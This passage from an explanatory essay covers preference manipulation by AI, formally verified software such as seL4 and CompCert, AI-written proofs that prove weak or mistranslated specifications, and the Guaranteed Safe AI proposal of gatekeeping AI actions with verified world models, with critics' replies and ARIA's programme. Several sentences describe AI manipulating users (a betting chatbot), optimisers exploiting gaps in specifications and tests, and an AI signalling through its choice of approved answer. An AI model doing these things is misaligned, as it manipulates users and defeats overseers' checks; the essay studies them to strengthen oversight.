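Carroll and colleagues show how hard it is to write a rule that allows one kind of influence and forbids the other. They imagine Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's scores are the same, so any rule that uses only the scores must treat the trainer and the conspiracy theories alike, though many people would welcome the first and object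 to the second.

The difference has to come from something not included in the numbers, and an obvious candidate is how the change came about. Diana may have signed up for the trainer last week and asked it to ignore her excuses, whereas Bob never asked anyone to change his views. To use this difference, an overseer would need a record of what the system did and what the person had agreed to, because the person's final satisfaction shows neither.

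But consent is an imperfect test. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order a burger. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow. A student also can't fully judge in advance whether to become someone who loves mathematics, because seeing its appeal is part of what the student would learn.

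Requiring honesty helps, but it doesn't cover everything either. It would stop the betting chatbot from inventing winnings, but the chatbot could still send true stories about jackpot winners every evening until the user no longer wanted to quit.

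## Verified software and the proposal to verify actions in the world

Some researchers want an AI system to prove, before it acts, that its action will stay within stated limits. Nobody would then have to discover side effects afterwards or rely on a user's opinion of the result. Similar proofs already exist for a few important programs, including a compiler and the core of an operating system. People have used and tested those programs long enough to show where faults remain.

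### What the proof of seL4 covers

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. Its main theorem is that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows:

behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours that the specification allows

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. Because the theorem covers every input and every sequence of requests, it rules out whole classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. On some processors, further proofs extend the result to the machine code. Other proofs show that the kernel prevents programs from changing or learning each other's data without permission.

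The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code were correct. The proofs about machine code have since removed the compiler from this list for some configurations. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains, including the following:

| Assumption | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The hand-written assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on ARM processors handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to hardware |
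| The boot code leaves memory in a consistent state | About 1,200 lines run before the proof applies |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | A faulty or altered chip can break any guarantee |
| Caches and address tables don't affect the kernel's behaviour | This is true only if the assembly code manages them correctly |
| Devices that write directly to memory behave properly | A faulty network card could overwrite the kernel |
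| The hardware model includes every way that information can leak | The developers know that this is false |

Whoever sets up the system also has to use the kernel correctly. The kernel prevents two programs from interfering with each other's data only if nobody has given them permission to do so.

According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a violation of the specification in the kernel's 10,000 or so lines of verified code since 2009. Over the same period, the developers have found small defects in every class of unverified code. They still run hundreds of tests on each change, including some of verified code, which can reveal that the specification isn't what they intended.

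### Faults where the proof ends

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code requires. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the outputs of the resulting programs. They found wrong-code errors in every compiler they tested, but the ones in CompCert were in parts the proof didn't cover, such as the front end that reads the source code. In a passage that seL4 quotes, they report spending about six years of processor time testing a newer version of CompCert without finding any wrong-code errors.

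Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 faults, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the systems' developers had proved correct.

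A program can also leak secrets through behavior that the hardware model leaves out. Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in 2018, exploits the way processors save time by guessing. Suppose a program checks that a requested position is below 16 before it reads that position in a list. An attacker asks for position 5,000. While the check is still in progress, the processor guesses that it will succeed, reads a secret byte from beyond the end of the list, say 83, and uses it to look up entry 83 in a table. The check then fails and the processor discards the result. But entry 83 is still in the processor's fast memory, so the attacker can work out the secret byte by timing a read of each of the table's 256 entries and seeing which is fastest.

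A proof about a program's outputs still holds when the program leaks information through its timing, because the program has returned nothing it shouldn't. seL4's proof of confidentiality likewise covers information stored in the kernel but not timing. As with secret numbers and sorting routines, someone has to think of timing before a proof can cover it.

### Proofs written by AI systems

Writing proofs takes so much labour that people rarely verify programs. AI systems are removing this obstacle. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs, usually allowing five attempts. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language in which an automatic solver does much of the proving. The figures were 44% for Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% for Lean. Those models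 are more than a year old, and AI systems have since become far better at formal proof.

Proving the wrong thing is harder to fix. Bursuc and colleagues blocked the obvious cheats, such as replacing a requirement with "true" or telling the checker to assume a contradiction. They then inspected five random successes for each language and source of tasks. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that the researchers' own AI translators had mistranslated. So roughly a quarter of the inspected proofs established something other than what the task's author intended, though the sample was small.

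One of the benchmark's tasks is to add two binary numbers, written as lists of digits with the smallest place first. The specification requires every digit of the result to be 0 or 1 and the result to have the right value. For 2 + 3, the list 1, 0, 1 meets the specification, and so does 1, 0, 1 followed by a million zeros. The extra zeros don't change the value, but a program that compares two results digit by digit could wrongly treat them as different.

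AI systems often write the specification as well, so the same system can choose what it has to prove. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examined an existing system that uses Claude Opus 4.7 to write programs in Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but the proof was tied to a condition defined in the specification in only 1.9%. The other programs may still be correct, because the test checks only how the proof refers to the specification, and a program can state the right requirement in another way. But an overseer can't tell from Dafny's acceptance alone whether the intended requirement has been proved. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites a study, VeriAct, which found that specifications accepted by a verifier are often wrong in meaning.

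Researchers can't always tell why a proof fails. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that either the specification or the prover may be at fault, and that even established benchmarks often contain reference specifications that people have checked only informally. Running specifications on examples can help. AfterVibe cites another benchmark in which this caught errors that a language model judge had missed. *AxDafny* (2026) warns of misplaced confidence in incomplete specifications. It also tests verified programs under a time limit, which can catch a correct program that is too slow.

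### From programs to actions

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending verification from programs to what AI systems do in the world. In this approach, a world model describes what could happen after an action, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the model, the action meets the specification, or proves an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The AI system can act only if the verifier approves.

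Let M(a) be the set of histories that the world model allows after an action a, and let S be the set of histories that the specification accepts. In the simplest case, the verifier proves that M(a) ⊆ S. For this to guarantee a good outcome, three things have to be true:

| What has to be true | How anyone could know |
|---|---|
| The real history h is in M(a) | By observation and scientific knowledge |
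| M(a) ⊆ S | By proof |
| Every history in S is acceptable | By human judgement |

As with a proof in Lean, the overseer doesn't have to read the proof or understand why the AI system chose the action, but must trust the model and the specification. The method is therefore a form of approval by foresight in which a model makes the predictions.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't give the same assurance, because tests can miss a serious failure, such as one that only a secret input triggers.

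### Keeping a room cold

Suppose a pharmacy has to keep a room of vaccines between 2 °C and 8 °C. The world model contains three assumptions:

- Heat from outside warms the room by between 0 and 0.5 degrees a minute.
- The cooler, when on, cools it by between 0.6 and 1.0 degrees a minute.
- The thermometer is never wrong by more than 0.3 degrees.

A thermostat reads the thermometer once a minute and turns the cooler on if it reads above 5, and off otherwise. The possible outcomes are:

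| True temperature now | Cooler | Temperature a minute later |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4.7 | Off | 2 to 5.2 |
| 4.7 to 5.3 | On or off, depending on the thermometer's error | 3.7 to 5.8 |
| 5.3 to 8 | On | 4.3 to 7.9 |

Every possible outcome lies between 2 and 8, so a room that starts in this range stays in it for as long as the assumptions hold. The proof covers every possible pattern of door openings without predicting them or giving them probabilities. Nora Ammann, who helped coordinate the work on the paper, defends this kind of model in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Such a model has to be accurate but doesn't have to be exact, so the real warming only has to fall within the range it allows.

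The proof doesn't apply if someone props the door open on a hot day and the room warms by 0.8 degrees a minute with the cooler off. Even with the cooler on, the temperature might then rise by 0.2 degrees a minute, going from 5.8 to 8 in 11 minutes. For cases like this, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong. Once the room has settled between 3.7 and 5.8 degrees, the model implies that the thermometer can't read above 6.1. An alarm that goes off above 6.1 would leave at least seven minutes to close the door.

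They also give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an action that the verifier approves for n steps stays safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million per minute, the room stays within its range for a day with probability at least 99.86%, but over a year the guaranteed probability falls to 59%. Guaranteeing 99% for a year would require an ε of about one in 52 million. No proof can establish the value of ε, and by the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in a million would take nearly six years of observation without a failure, provided conditions stayed the same.

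Suppose an AI system replaces the thermostat and tries to save money by cooling the room when electricity is cheap. Even if its reasons are too complicated for anyone to follow, a gatekeeper can vet each decision by checking whether the old thermostat could safely take over a minute later. The gatekeeper lets the AI system leave the cooler off if the thermometer reads 7.2 or less, because the temperature can then be at most 7.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 8. It lets the AI system turn the cooler on if the thermometer reads at least 3.3, because the temperature can't then fall below 3.3 − 0.3 − 1.0 = 2. Otherwise, the thermostat takes over. Ammann describes a general version of this design, in which the verifier has to check only a few steps ahead.

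### Running a company

Suppose a company with 1,000 customers asks an AI system to run it, and someone tries to write a specification like the one for the cold room. A natural first rule is that the bank balance must never fall below £100,000. The company has £200,000 and spends £60,000 a month, and each customer normally pays £80 a month.

If the model's assumptions about customers are as cautious as the other model's were about the door, it must allow for any number of customers to stop paying at any time. With no income, the balance would be £80,000 after two months, so the verifier would reject every plan that continued the present spending but approve a plan to dismiss everyone and close the company.

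To approve anything more useful, the verifier needs a stronger assumption, for example that at least 900 customers pay every month, which would bring in £72,000 and cover the spending. If each customer paid with probability 97% and decided independently, an average of 970 would pay, and a month with fewer than 900 would be 13 standard deviations below that, which practically never happens. But one news story about a data leak could persuade half of them to leave together. The guarantee would then depend on a forecast of how people influence each other, which is much harder to justify than a limit on how fast a room warms up.

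The rule about the bank balance also leaves out most of what the company's owners care about. The AI system could satisfy it while misleading customers or neglecting the backups. Some further rules are easy to write:

- Two people must approve any payment above £10,000.
- No connection from outside may reach the customer database.
- The company must keep each day's backup for 30 days.

But the specification should also forbid harm to customers and employees, and nobody knows how to write that rule precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Forbidding advice that the chatbot believes is harmful would require a reliable way to find out what it believes.

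### Guaranteeing only part of what matters

A specification can be useful even if it is far from complete. Proofs of the three easy rules would have prevented the open port and the missing backups in the month of server management, although they wouldn't have made the company well run. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest managing a shared data centre as one possible use, with a specification that covers security, legal limits and a fair division of computing power.

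They also point out that a system must be able to satisfy a safety specification completely, unlike a profit target, so that pushing further brings no benefit. The specification itself then creates no pressure to keep optimizing, but the company will still want profit. A search for the most profitable plan that the verifier approves will tend to exploit whatever the specification omits, as the search for fast GPU programs exploited gaps in its tests.

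A rough model is sometimes enough for a complicated task. Ammann describes a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the ball's contact with the soft rubber of the bat, which the researchers approximated with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, though nobody proved a limit on the model's error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents should learn models whose error people can measure. For the cold room, a week of data could tighten the assumption about heat, but data from a mild week couldn't show what happens in a heatwave.

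### What critics doubt

In a passage that Ammann quotes, Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that any guarantee would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, but had no proof that the landing would succeed. Dickson thought that advocates were promising a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the approach requires only a limit on the probability of harm. The 2024 paper does allow for such limits, as Martinez Suñe says, but that doesn't make them any easier to justify.

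Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every strategy for making AI safe depends on assumptions, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions can be valuable, as with seL4, whose developers know which few pieces of code and hardware to worry about. For a company, the assumptions would include how customers, competitors and employees behave, and no short list would cover them.

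Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This seems true, but such a model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form that people can't read, as in the example of the diamond vault.

Biology shows the disagreement most clearly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that verifies that the risk of harmful uses is below a limit before a machine makes a piece of DNA. Hatfield-Dodds considers this wildly beyond current science, since researchers don't even know what all human DNA does. Ammann answers that a virus has to get into a cell, so it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This wouldn't require simulating a whole body. If a virus had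 30 proteins and the cells had 5,000 on their surface, there would be 150,000 pairs to check.

Ammann accepts that the check would also block some useful gene therapies and that the full plan is beyond current capabilities. The check also wouldn't cover DNA that does harm in another way, such as a gene that lets bacteria produce a toxin. In the discussion below Ammann's reply, Steve Omohundro, another of the paper's authors, proposes that the machine make only sequences on an approved list. Proving that the machine obeys this rule would be much simpler, but only because a safety board has already judged which sequences are safe. A scientist with a new sequence would have to wait for the board's approval.

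People are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of ways each person might behave and requiring the verifier to check them all. For the company's customers, a large set ruled out every useful plan, but a small one might have missed what they actually did. Ammann concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on individual behavior when people's differences don't average out.

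An AI system could also use an approved answer to influence the people who read it. Ammann proposes proving that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI system can choose only whether to give it. That choice conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 delivery schedules met the specification, choosing one could convey 10 bits. The proposal suits calculations with a single right answer, but few business decisions have one.

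Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits as well as practical ones. Young argues in part that even simplified ways for a system to verify its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This matters less for systems designed to be easy to verify, as Omohundro recommends, but a company's customers and competitors aren't designed that way.

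One critic, who attended the workshop where the authors drafted the paper, complains in the same discussion that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they defend the approach as feasible, but about advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. Ammann does give a narrower purpose, which is to get useful work out of AI systems that may be too dangerous to deal with directly. The suggested uses include electrical grids, supply chains and secure software. The cold room's guarantee holds only while its model is accurate, so monitoring still has a purpose, although the critic thinks a real guarantee would make it pointless. People who hear the word "guaranteed" may not realise that the guarantee depends on the model.

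### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas, Safeguarded AI, has moved towards software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began the £59 million programme in 2024, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

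In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems because general ones were improving so quickly. Ammann has since become director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. The revised plan of May 2026, set out in Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, moves £18 million from training AI models to building open-source tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also accepts that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

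The tools should let many AI agents write proofs in parallel while people inspect the specifications and assumptions. Ammann expects that trust "concentrates" in these as AI takes over the proving, so part of the programme aims to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

The first applications will be in cybersecurity, where verification already has a good record. In an earlier American defence programme, systems built with seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including attacks on a helicopter with people on board. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a call for proposals, open until July 1, 2026, from teams that would build and verify security-critical components or try to break them. ARIA's programme is due to end in late 2027.

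ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical industries but let the existing ones finish. In one, researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients.
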